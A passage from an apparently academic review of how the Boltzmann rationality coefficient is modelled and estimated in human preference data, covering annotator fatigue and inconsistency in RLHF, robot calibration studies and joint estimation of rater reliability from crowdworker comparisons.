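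Hess and Rose then repeated the comparison with lognormal preferences. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so adding a random β no longer changed the shape of the distribution. A model with correlated preferences and a constant β had a log-likelihood of −9,326.70, and one with uncorrelated preferences and a random β had −9,326.45 with the same number of parameters. Hess and Rose attribute such small differences to simulation error. The data therefore can't distinguish between the two models, which explain differences between people in opposite ways.

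Hess and Rose consider the more flexible shape the only correct interpretation of Fiebig and colleagues' model, and say that Fiebig and colleagues accept it as an alternative interpretation. Hess and Train (2017) take a similar position in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, showing that the standard model with correlated random preferences already allows for variation in β and that the model with a separate random β is a restricted form of the standard model.

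For modelling tiredness, the best reply is that the objection concerns only random variation. Hess and Rose explicitly exempt models in which β depends on something the analyst has measured, and they encourage this approach. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe the simplest version, in which two groups have the same preferences but different amounts of noise. A model with β(z) is exempt if someone has recorded z, for example as hours worked. Hess and Rose still warn that the estimated effect of a measured variable on β may absorb differences in preferences that the model leaves out. The objection also applies again if the analyst lets tiredness affect β and preferences by unobserved amounts that differ between raters.

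### Practice as a changing estimate of reward

Surveys often show improvement with practice, but this need not mean that β has risen. People may instead be finding out what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model this with a fixed β and an estimate of the reward that changes over time. At step t, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to

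exp(β·R̂ₜ(a))

where R̂ₜ is the person's current estimate. They assume that the average error in this estimate shrinks to zero as the person makes more choices.

If β is 2 and the true reward gap is 1, a beginner who thinks the gap is 0.25 picks the better option 62% of the time, and 88% of the time after learning the true gap. If the true gap were known throughout, a rise in β from 0.5 to 2 would produce the same percentages. But a beginner can be wrong about which option is better and choose the worse one most of the time, which a positive β can't account for. People may learn about some features sooner than others, so the weights would not stay proportional. In a survey about rail travel, Hess and colleagues found that respondents became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, but by different degrees. They suggest that respondents were discovering their true preferences.

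The choice of model affects how a learner should treat early answers. If β was low, the early answers are noisy but point in the right direction on average, so the learner should give them less weight. If the person's estimate was wrong, the early answers can point in the wrong direction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the effect of these errors eventually disappears. A learner that knows β can calculate rewards from how often the person has chosen each option so far, and its average error shrinks to zero. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks to zero, it can still identify the best option but not the differences in reward between options.

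In their model, the person sees the true reward after each choice. A rater who compares two answers usually gets no such feedback, so practice might make the rater faster and more consistent without improving the rater's estimate.

### A hypothesis about annotators under strain

Annotation work differs from choice surveys in that raters may spend weeks reading disturbing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this strain changes what raters favour, and set out a way to look for the effect. In their model, the rater's condition enters the reward itself:

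P(A over B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

This is a preference shift, with β fixed at 1. They present it as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect. The motivating evidence comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare answers from language models.

Using a large number of raters would not remove the bias that strain causes. Suppose that raters produce a fraction f of the answers under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ, however many answers there are. If strain affects 20% of answers and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits this split learns a reward gap of about 0.12 between two responses that should have equal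 rewards.

Training a language model on this reward can enlarge the effect. The usual training method penalises departures from the original model, with a penalty strength of λ. In the ideal solution, an extra reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their values for f and δ are illustrative.

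A persistent fall in β would also show in averaged answers. If 20% of answers come from raters whose β has dropped from 2 to 0.5, a pair that would have split 88–12 splits 83–17. Unlike a preference shift, a fall in β would leave pairs with equal rewards at 50–50.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts may also make similar errors. This does not change the average shift, but it makes the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for clusters of equal size. If each cluster has n raters, who give one answer each, and the correlation between answers within a cluster is ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

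N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. The standard error of a percentage near 50% rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a shift of three points. Nobody has measured ρ for this kind of work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters favour responses that comfort the user immediately, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions about it:

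- Raters prefer unconditionally validating responses more strongly the longer their exposure to distressing content.
- Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts from distressed users, affected models offer more validation for each suggestion or referral.
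- On prompts that fall between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively and seldom give a formulaic refusal.

Testing the prediction about exposure would be the most direct approach, but it requires records that companies keep private. Even then, raters might choose validating responses more often only because their choices have become noisier. If fresh raters choose such responses 30% of the time, halving β raises the figure to 40%. Only a rise past 50% would rule out this explanation. The other predictions concern the behaviour of trained models, which has many possible causes, such as a company making its model warm on purpose.

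The planned pilot study would test whether the pattern can be measured reliably. It would use three versions of Tulu 3, a family of openly available language models, taken from successive stages of training. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, for 3,000 responses. The prompts are split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would count features such as validating phrases and suggestions to seek help, and the researchers would check a fifth of the responses by other methods. They would then test whether the pattern is stronger on distress prompts and whether this difference varies between the versions.

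The pilot can't show that raters' strain caused anything. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the new comparisons at one training stage, so any change at that stage might come from its preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias could spread this way from one model to another, even without human raters.

### How inconsistent annotators are

There is better evidence that annotators contradict themselves, but not about the conditions in which they do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard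 deviation of the within-person differences.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The overall figure for PRISM is much lower than the median, presumably because the annotators with many similar pairs were more consistent than the rest. PRISM and PluriHarms are also hard to compare, because Ghafouri and colleagues required closer similarity in PRISM. Some of the inconsistency could reflect real differences between items that are similar but not identical.

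PRISM also includes items that the same person rated more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt and reply were identical but the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. These cases can't be used to estimate a test–retest rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

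They classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences the person constructed on the spot. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the category, but this is partly circular because they used the content to decide between the two categories. A change in the annotator's mood, attention or use of the scale could also have produced many of these differences.

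PluriHarms looks more closely at seven pairs of prompts rated by 100 annotators. For the three pairs that the paper treats as equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the differences between an annotator's two ratings were larger than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and rated much the same request, in different technical wording, 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the answers rated the less harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points. With only seven pairs, these percentages could depend heavily on the particular wordings.

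The more inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points higher than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the ratings more permissive rather than adding symmetric noise. If the two groups are of equal size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 that the abstract gives as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

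Noise on a bounded scale could produce the same correlation. An annotator who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two ratings that differ by 15 points, so they will count as both strict and consistent. Random answers also pull a person's average toward the middle of the scale, so noisy annotators will look permissive if most prompts deserve a high rating. Similarly, noisy choices can look like a change in risk aversion when most of the sure payments are on one side.

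Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but removing people at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. It could make the model worse if the excluded people had unusual but genuine views about harm.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the annotators' inconsistency. This would be expected whether the inconsistency came from temporary conditions or from the wording of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so obvious carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

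### Time on task in annotation

An analyst could apply the survey test to annotation by grouping answers by the hour of the shift, fitting the reward model's weights separately for each hour, and checking whether the weights stay proportional. This would be straightforward with the right data, which must include rater identities, timestamps and a random order of tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that public datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and usually lack information about workload, breaks and earlier assignments. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the more widely used datasets seldom have the same person rate an item twice. Without a record of the raters' condition, an analyst would have to infer it from the answers, as some methods for crowdworkers do.

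Published measurements of how time on task affects preference annotation seem to be scarce, and the one study available here provides weak evidence. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, assigned 15 professional annotators to three groups of five. One group chose between two answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to express support and opposition separately. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour with simple choices, 0.06 with the five-point scale and 0.03 with the sliders, which Du proposed. But Du does not define this measure of quality, so the figures can't be converted into a change in β, and with only five people per group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

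Du also had annotators repeat a tenth of the examples after a week. Self-agreement was 0.73 for simple choices. If this is the share of identical answers, and all the pairs were equally difficult, each annotator would have picked their usual option about 84% of the time. Du does not break self-agreement down by how long the annotators had been working.

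## Robot and simulation studies that fit the coefficient

Researchers can seldom tell from annotation records how reliable a rater was at a given moment, partly because nobody knows the true rewards of the answers. Robotics researchers can avoid this problem with a calibration task, in which they tell people what reward to pursue. They can then use people's choices to estimate β itself, not only the product of β and the reward gap.

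### Fitting β to known rewards

The main evidence that calibration helps comes from Ghosal and colleagues (2022, revised 2023). They collect choices made under a known reward, find the β that makes those choices most likely, and use it to infer an unknown reward from new choices. At the best-fitting β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward the person obtained. For example, if a person picks the better of two options whose rewards differ by 1 in 73% of comparisons, the estimated β is about 1.

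Short calibration tasks give imprecise estimates. The information formula for β implies that the standard error from 20 comparisons is at least about a third of β, even if every gap has the ideal size. If a person makes no mistakes, the estimate of β is infinite. With gaps of 1, a rater with β = 2 has an 8% chance of making no mistakes in 20 comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors of only 0.05 to 0.06, but they don't give the scale or say which values of β these errors cover.

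The simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, where each of four colours had its own reward and one corner was the goal. They gave three types of feedback: demonstrating a path, comparing two paths, and choosing where a robot should stop along its planned path. Calibration used four random reward functions with five responses each. The learner then received five responses about an unknown reward and weighed 1,000 candidates. The experiment compared the regret from using the fitted β, the usual default of 1, and the true β. Regret is 0 if a robot following the inferred reward does as well as possible, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

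The fitted β did about as well as the true one for all three types of feedback. The default β did much worse than the fitted one when people were noisier than the default implies, but about as well when they were more reliable.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with human biases. When these people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner given the biases. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. Their best β varied from one reward function to another, and when the bias was strong, no candidate reward explained their behaviour well. The Boltzmann model fitted extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward, so the learner couldn't identify the correct one.

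Seven people then played the same game. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers inferred each reward using a β fitted to the other four. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's piece keep sliding if the player pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

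Each person contributed five trials, so these p-values are probably too small if the tests treated all 35 trials as independent, as the paper's error bars do. The players were also pursuing rewards displayed on a screen, so the study measured how well they could play the game, which may differ from how reliably they judge what they want.

### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β accurately to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions, two of which are not true in general.

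One proposition is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. However, the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 under the true reward and by 1 under another candidate. A perfect chooser picks A. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 55% under the true reward and 73% under the other candidate, so the other candidate fits better. Many varied comparisons can correct this, but five may be too few.

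They also claim that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers only β at zero and infinity, and confidence can fall in between. For example, if one candidate favours the chosen option by 0.1 and another by 10, the learner gives the second a probability of 66% at β = 1 but only 50% at β = 100, because both then explain the choice almost perfectly.

The remaining proposition is correct: a mistake makes the likelihood of the true reward fall exponentially as the assumed β rises. But inference depends on how that likelihood compares with those of the other candidate rewards, which may fall just as fast.

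A simpler argument supports the advice better. Suppose A is either better or worse than B by 1, with equal probability, and the rater's β is 0.5. After one answer, the learner should be 62% confident that the rater picked the better option. If it assumes β = 5, it will be 99.3% confident and wrong 38% of the time. If it assumes β = 0.05, it will be only 51% confident. A standard score for such predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, where lower is better. The score averages 0.663 with the correct β, 0.687 with β = 0.05 and 1.89 with β = 5, compared with 0.693 for ignoring the answer. In this example, overestimating β can be worse than ignoring the answer, but underestimating it never is.

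However, a learner that underestimates β needs more answers to reach the same confidence. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β also increased the error in the inferred reward values, although it hardly affected regret.

### Choosing which feedback to request

A learner that can choose its questions also needs β to decide what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more when β was low, even if the person had the same β for both. A demonstrator chooses from a huge number of options, many of which reveal little about the reward, and a noisy demonstrator often picks one of these. A comparison can offer two revealing options, but the learner has to guess which two to ask about.

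For example, suppose one of 28 options is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The learner knows that the best option is one of a particular eight, each equally likely. It can let the person choose from all 28 or ask about two of the eight.

| β | Information from a choice among all 28 | Information from a choice between two of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1 | 0.040 bits | 0.040 bits |
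| 2 | 0.27 bits | 0.12 bits |

Here the learner should ask a rested person (β = 2) to choose freely and a tired person (β = 0.5) to compare pairs.

The advice to guess β low does not apply to choosing questions. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, while the learner assumed 1 for everything. Comparisons were much more reliable than the learner assumed, so it asked for too few of them, and correcting the β it used to choose questions improved the results considerably. In another simulation, the learner assumed a β of 10, which was too high for every type of feedback. In that case, using the right β to interpret the answers mattered more than using it to choose the questions.

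### Calibrating a rested rater who then gets tired

All of these experiments assume that β stays the same after calibration. If a rater has β = 2 during calibration but β = 0.5 at work, the learner will infer a gap of 0.25 for every true gap of 1. If the rater is tired throughout the work, the ranking stays the same, but the learner is overconfident. In the example where A is better or worse by 1, three more answers for A than for B would make the learner 99.8% sure that A is better, when it should be 82% sure. If the rater tires partway through, the ranking can change too.

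Repeating the calibration task during the shift would help, but it takes many questions. With 20 ideal comparisons at the start and 20 at the end, if β fell by half, the drop would be only about 1.5 standard errors. About 40 at each time would bring it to two. The calibration task also has to be as sensitive to tiredness as the real work. A tired rater may still read scores off a coloured grid reliably but miss a false claim in a long answer.

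Ghosal and colleagues' user study can't show whether β changed over time. Participants gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice and fatigue changed along with the type of feedback. For most of the reward functions, the fitted β also came from sessions before and after the one it was tested on, which would average out a steady decline in β.

Calibration has not become standard practice. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several types of feedback, sets the β of its simulated people by hand, using 5 for comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections. Horter and colleagues do vary β, but they base it on the likely bias in each comparison.

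Estimating β requires a known reward only when the unit of reward is not fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the requirement without this condition, on the grounds that the data do not otherwise identify β. In Ghosal and colleagues' grid, every candidate reward has the same overall size, which fixes the unit, and they point out that one could estimate β while the reward is still unknown.

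### A low β as a warning

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate β and the reward together to test whether a robot's reward model can capture what a person is trying to teach. If β is low under every candidate reward, they infer that the model is probably missing something.

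The robot assigns a probability to each combination of a reward θ and a coefficient β. When a person demonstrates a path, it multiplies each probability by the probability of that path under the combination, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(path, given θ and β) × old belief(θ, β)

Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup starts with two possible rewards, one for staying near the table and one for avoiding a laptop, and two possible values of β, 3 and 0.1. All four combinations are equally likely at first. Of the three possible paths, one is worth 1 under the table reward only, one is worth 1 under the laptop reward only, and one is worth 0 under both.

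| Combination | After the table path | After the path worth 0 under both |
|---|---|---|
| Table reward, β = 3 | 56% | 6% |
| Table reward, β = 0.1 | 22% | 44% |
| Laptop reward, β = 3 | 3% | 6% |
| Laptop reward, β = 0.1 | 20% | 44% |

The table path makes the robot fairly confident in the table reward and in a high β. The path worth 0 under both rewards gives no evidence about which reward is right, but it puts 88% of the probability on the low β. Bobu and colleagues propose that in that case the robot ask for clarification or discard the demonstration.

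The low β also reduces the error caused by an accidental resemblance. If the third path were worth 0.3 under the laptop reward, a robot that always assumed β = 3 would give that reward a probability of 70% after one demonstration, compared with 54% for a robot that used both values of β.

In the real experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, with 19 combinations of weights on these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct reward. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the model's features, β was low under every reward.

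The method failed when the features overlapped. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. The method also had trouble with a feature the robot did know, distance from the table. The best way to stay close to the table was to lower the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy. Combining all 12 demonstrations identified the right reward.

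A robot that learns from a push during a task needs a faster method, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower the arm slightly by accident. The twist takes much more effort than lowering the arm that far would need, so β is low. The robot uses data from earlier pushes to turn β into a probability that the person meant to change a known feature, and it learns less from the push when that probability is low.

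Twelve other people tested this method against one with a fixed β. When they corrected something that the robot's reward model left out, estimating β reduced regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. Estimating β stopped the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion from these corrections, but did not teach it the missing feature. When the model contained the relevant feature, regret did not differ detectably between the two methods (p = 0.9991).

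### Updating β as a person moves

This approach builds on *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which used β to help a small drone avoid a walking person. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal by the shortest route. If the person steps around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect, they look irrational under this model, and the estimate of β falls. The drone then predicts a wider range of movements and leaves more room.

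Fisac and colleagues let β change over time. Before each new observation, the drone shifts its probabilities for β slightly toward equal, so older observations gradually lose influence. Suppose a high β gives a direct step toward the goal a probability of 90% and each of three other directions about 3%, while a low β gives all four directions 25%. After five direct steps, a drone without this adjustment would need to observe four steps in other directions before it considered the low β more likely. If it shifted its probabilities a tenth of the way toward equal each time, it would need only two.

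They tested the method by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people and simulating the drone's flight. When the drone knew about everything in the room, updating β performed about as well as fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When there was a spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone generally kept further from the person than either fixed version and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds earlier. Because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the drone. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation.

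The same forgetting rule could track a rater who gradually tires, but the forgetting would have to be much slower. The motion-capture system measured a walker's position about 235 times per second, whereas a rater might take minutes over one comparison.

### Poor fit or poor condition?

Ghosal and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well a person gives a certain type of feedback. Fisac and colleagues use the same formula but explicitly treat β as confidence in the robot's model, regardless of how rational the person actually is. As the example of an omitted feature showed, raters can have a low fitted β without being noisy.

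The right response to a low β depends on its cause. If a rater is tired, the learner should give the answers less weight or wait until the rater has rested. If the reward model is missing a feature, rest won't help, and the designer needs to find out what the rater cares about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a wrong reward model from a wrong model of human choice. For example, a drunk person who pushes the robot's arm clumsily would waste effort and get a low β, so the robot might ignore a correction that its reward model could represent.

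A calibration task with a known reward could help show whether general tiredness explains a fall in a rater's β. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation if β falls on the real work but stays high on a calibration task of similar difficulty, and a more plausible one if β falls on both. None of these studies combined the two methods or deliberately changed a person's condition.

A flexible reward model makes the warning less useful, because it can fit almost any single choice. Bobu and colleagues expect such models to need much more varied data to reveal a missing feature. Their tests used only three features, whereas a reward model for a chat assistant is a large neural network.

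### When irrational choices are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan show in *Human irrationality* that irrational choices can reveal more about a person's reward than perfectly rational ones. They simulated people with different biases and gave the learner an exact model of each bias. In 20 small random environments, every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that revealed more than perfect rationality did. Moderate optimism was the most informative, and Boltzmann noise with β = 10 was also more informative than perfect choice.

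A perfectly rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. If one option is worth 0 and another is worth either 1 or 2, a rational person always picks the second, so the choice doesn't show whether it is worth 1 or 2. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so its value can be inferred from repeated choices.

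Tired raters can therefore be more informative than rested ones about large reward gaps. When the gap is 5, a rested rater with β = 2 almost never makes a mistake, and a tired rater's answer at β = 0.5 carries nearly 100 times as much information about the size of the gap. For nearly equal options, as shown earlier, the rested rater's answers are more informative. The learner can infer the size of the gap from the tired rater's mistakes only if it knows β.

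Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar effect in a driving simulation. The learner had to infer which of four weights a driver placed on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, so their driving revealed almost nothing about the weight (0.004 of a possible 1.386 nats). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed 0.696 nats, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

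The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. A learner that instead assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour altogether. Some of this harm probably came from the high β, since Ghosal and colleagues found that raising the assumed value from 1 to 5 made inference from short-sighted demonstrations worse. In many cases, though, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. If alcohol makes people short-sighted, for example, a learner with a rough model of short-sightedness might recover more of what they want than one that only lowers β.

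## Crowdworker comparisons: estimating rewards and reliability together

Companies often buy comparisons from crowdworkers, who are paid a small amount for each short online task. Some read carefully, some click at random to earn more per hour, and some misunderstand the question. Platforms usually check reliability with gold questions, whose answers they already know. These work like a calibration task, but Shejole and colleagues call them inefficient and costly in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*.

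The alternative is to estimate each worker's reliability from how well their answers fit everyone else's. Existing methods give each person one coefficient, but with small changes they could give a person a different coefficient for each condition.

### The joint likelihood

Suppose many raters compare items that have the same rewards for everyone, and each rater s has a coefficient β_s. The probability of the whole dataset is

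L(r, β) = product over all comparisons of σ(β_s × (r(winner) − r(loser)))

Joint estimation searches for the rewards and coefficients that maximize L. A rater gets a high coefficient if she usually picks items with high fitted rewards, and an item gets a high reward if raters with high coefficients usually pick it. These estimates depend on each other, but the data still constrain them because careful raters agree with each other on many pairs, while random clickers agree with others only by chance.

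In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata and colleagues use this agreement to find the ratios between raters' coefficients without calibration data. They also analyse how much the reward estimates worsen if the learner assumes that all raters are equally rational. They report that, in experiments, agents acting on the learned rewards performed better with joint estimation.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to language models that judge other models' answers. It proves that the fitted rewards and coefficients approach the true ones as the data grow, once a convention has fixed the unit of reward. The proof assumes that judges and pairs are sampled at random and that at least two items differ in reward. In simulations, the joint model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true rewards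 about 95% of the time. The intervals from a model that gave all judges the same coefficient contained them less often as the data grew, because they shrank around biased estimates.

### An alternating algorithm

The likelihood is hard to maximise directly because each coefficient multiplies the rewards. But if the coefficients are known, fitting the rewards is an ordinary regression, and if the rewards are known, one can fit each rater's coefficient separately. The usual algorithm therefore alternates:

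1. Give every rater the same positive coefficient.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and fit the rewards.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and fit each rater's coefficient.
4. Normalise the rewards to a mean of zero and a root-mean-square of 1, and rescale the coefficients to match.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

Shejole and colleagues make steps 2 and 3 quick with a device called Pólya–Gamma augmentation. Write η for the log-odds of an answer under the current estimates, which is β_s times the reward gap. The exact log-likelihood of the answer, log σ(η), has no simple formula for its maximum when summed over many answers. The algorithm replaces it with a quadratic, η/2 − κη²/2, where

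κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η)

The number κ is ¼ when η is zero and falls to about 0.12 when η is 4. It comes from imagining that each comparison has a hidden random variable with a Pólya–Gamma distribution, and κ is the average of that variable given the current estimates. Calculating κ is the expectation step of an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, and maximising the quadratics is the maximisation step. The best coefficient for a rater is then

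β_s = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

where d is the fitted reward of the option she picked minus that of the option she rejected. The rewards come from a set of linear equations in which each answer pushes in proportion to the rater's coefficient.

For example, suppose Ana picks A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons and Ben picks A in 6 of 10.

| Step | Reward gap, A minus B | Ana's β | Ben's β |
|---|---|---|---|
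| Start | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fit the rewards | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fit the coefficients | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Normalise | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After a second round | 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| At convergence | 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

In the first round κ is ¼ throughout. Ana's values of d are +1 eight times and −1 twice, so they sum to 6 and her coefficient is 6/(2 × 10 × ¼) = 1.2. Ben's sum to 2, which gives 0.4. Normalising moves the rewards from ±0.5 to ±1 and halves both coefficients. At convergence the model reproduces Ana's 80% and Ben's 60% exactly. The gap of 2 between the rewards is set by convention, while the ratio of about 3.4 between the coefficients is estimated from the data. If Ana and Ben later disagree about a new pair, the fit will give Ana's answer more weight.

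The rewards have to be updated first in this example because, when they are all zero, every d is zero and the answers provide no information about the raters. Shejole and colleagues also start the rewards at zero, but their pseudocode updates the coefficients first. Followed literally, it would leave everything at zero, so their code presumably uses the other order.

### What the convergence proof covers

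An EM algorithm never lowers the likelihood, and under standard conditions it settles at a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. A better solution may exist elsewhere, so Shejole and colleagues try to show that each maximisation step comes close to its best possible result.

The products β_s × r(item) form a table with one row per worker and one column per item. Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the table has rank one. Each comparison measures the difference between two entries in a row, and the maximisation step amounts to recovering the table from these measurements. Earlier work on this problem requires the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements nearly preserve the overall size of any low-rank table. Under this property, every local optimum of the step lies near the global one, at a distance that depends on how well a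 rank-one table can fit the measurements.

The proof assumes that workers and items are drawn uniformly at random and that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Since the coefficients are at most 1, this reward range means no worker can pick the better option more than 55% of the time. The algorithm, however, scales the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, well outside this range.

Another assumption is that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. With K items, a worker can then make at most K − 1 comparisons, so M workers make fewer than MK in total. But with the constants in the proof, the restricted isometry property requires over a million times MK comparisons, so the two conditions can't both hold. The guarantee that the likelihood keeps rising doesn't depend on these assumptions, although strictly it applies to the algorithm without the penalties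 that the researchers add for stability. The main reason to use the method is how well it performs in tests.

### Tests with spammers and adversaries

Shejole and colleagues used two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. Both questions have correct answers, so the researchers could check the fitted rankings against them, but neither dataset measures what people prefer.

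| Method | Pairs in the right order, faces | Pairs in the right order, passages | Running time, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one coefficient for all | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Separate coefficients, EM algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |
| Separate coefficients, gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Crowd-BT, an older method | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |

Separate coefficients improved the face ranking by only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions about pairs with a large age difference. The improvement was larger for the passages, where Crowd-BT did best. Crowd-BT assumes that a worker follows the shared rewards with some probability and the reversed rewards otherwise. The two ways of fitting the Boltzmann model gave almost the same accuracy, so the EM algorithm's main advantage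 is speed.

The differences were greater when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. A further test mixed all three types equally. Each spammer made about as many comparisons as a real worker, and spammers eventually made up 44% of all workers. The Bradley–Terry ranking got much worse, while the methods with a Boltzmann coefficient for each worker consistently did best.

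One would expect this from the formulas. A random clicker's coefficient is close to zero, so their answers get almost no weight. The same is true of someone who always picks the left side, provided the items appear in random positions. Someone who reverses every answer gets a negative coefficient, so the algorithm flips their answers back and learns from them.

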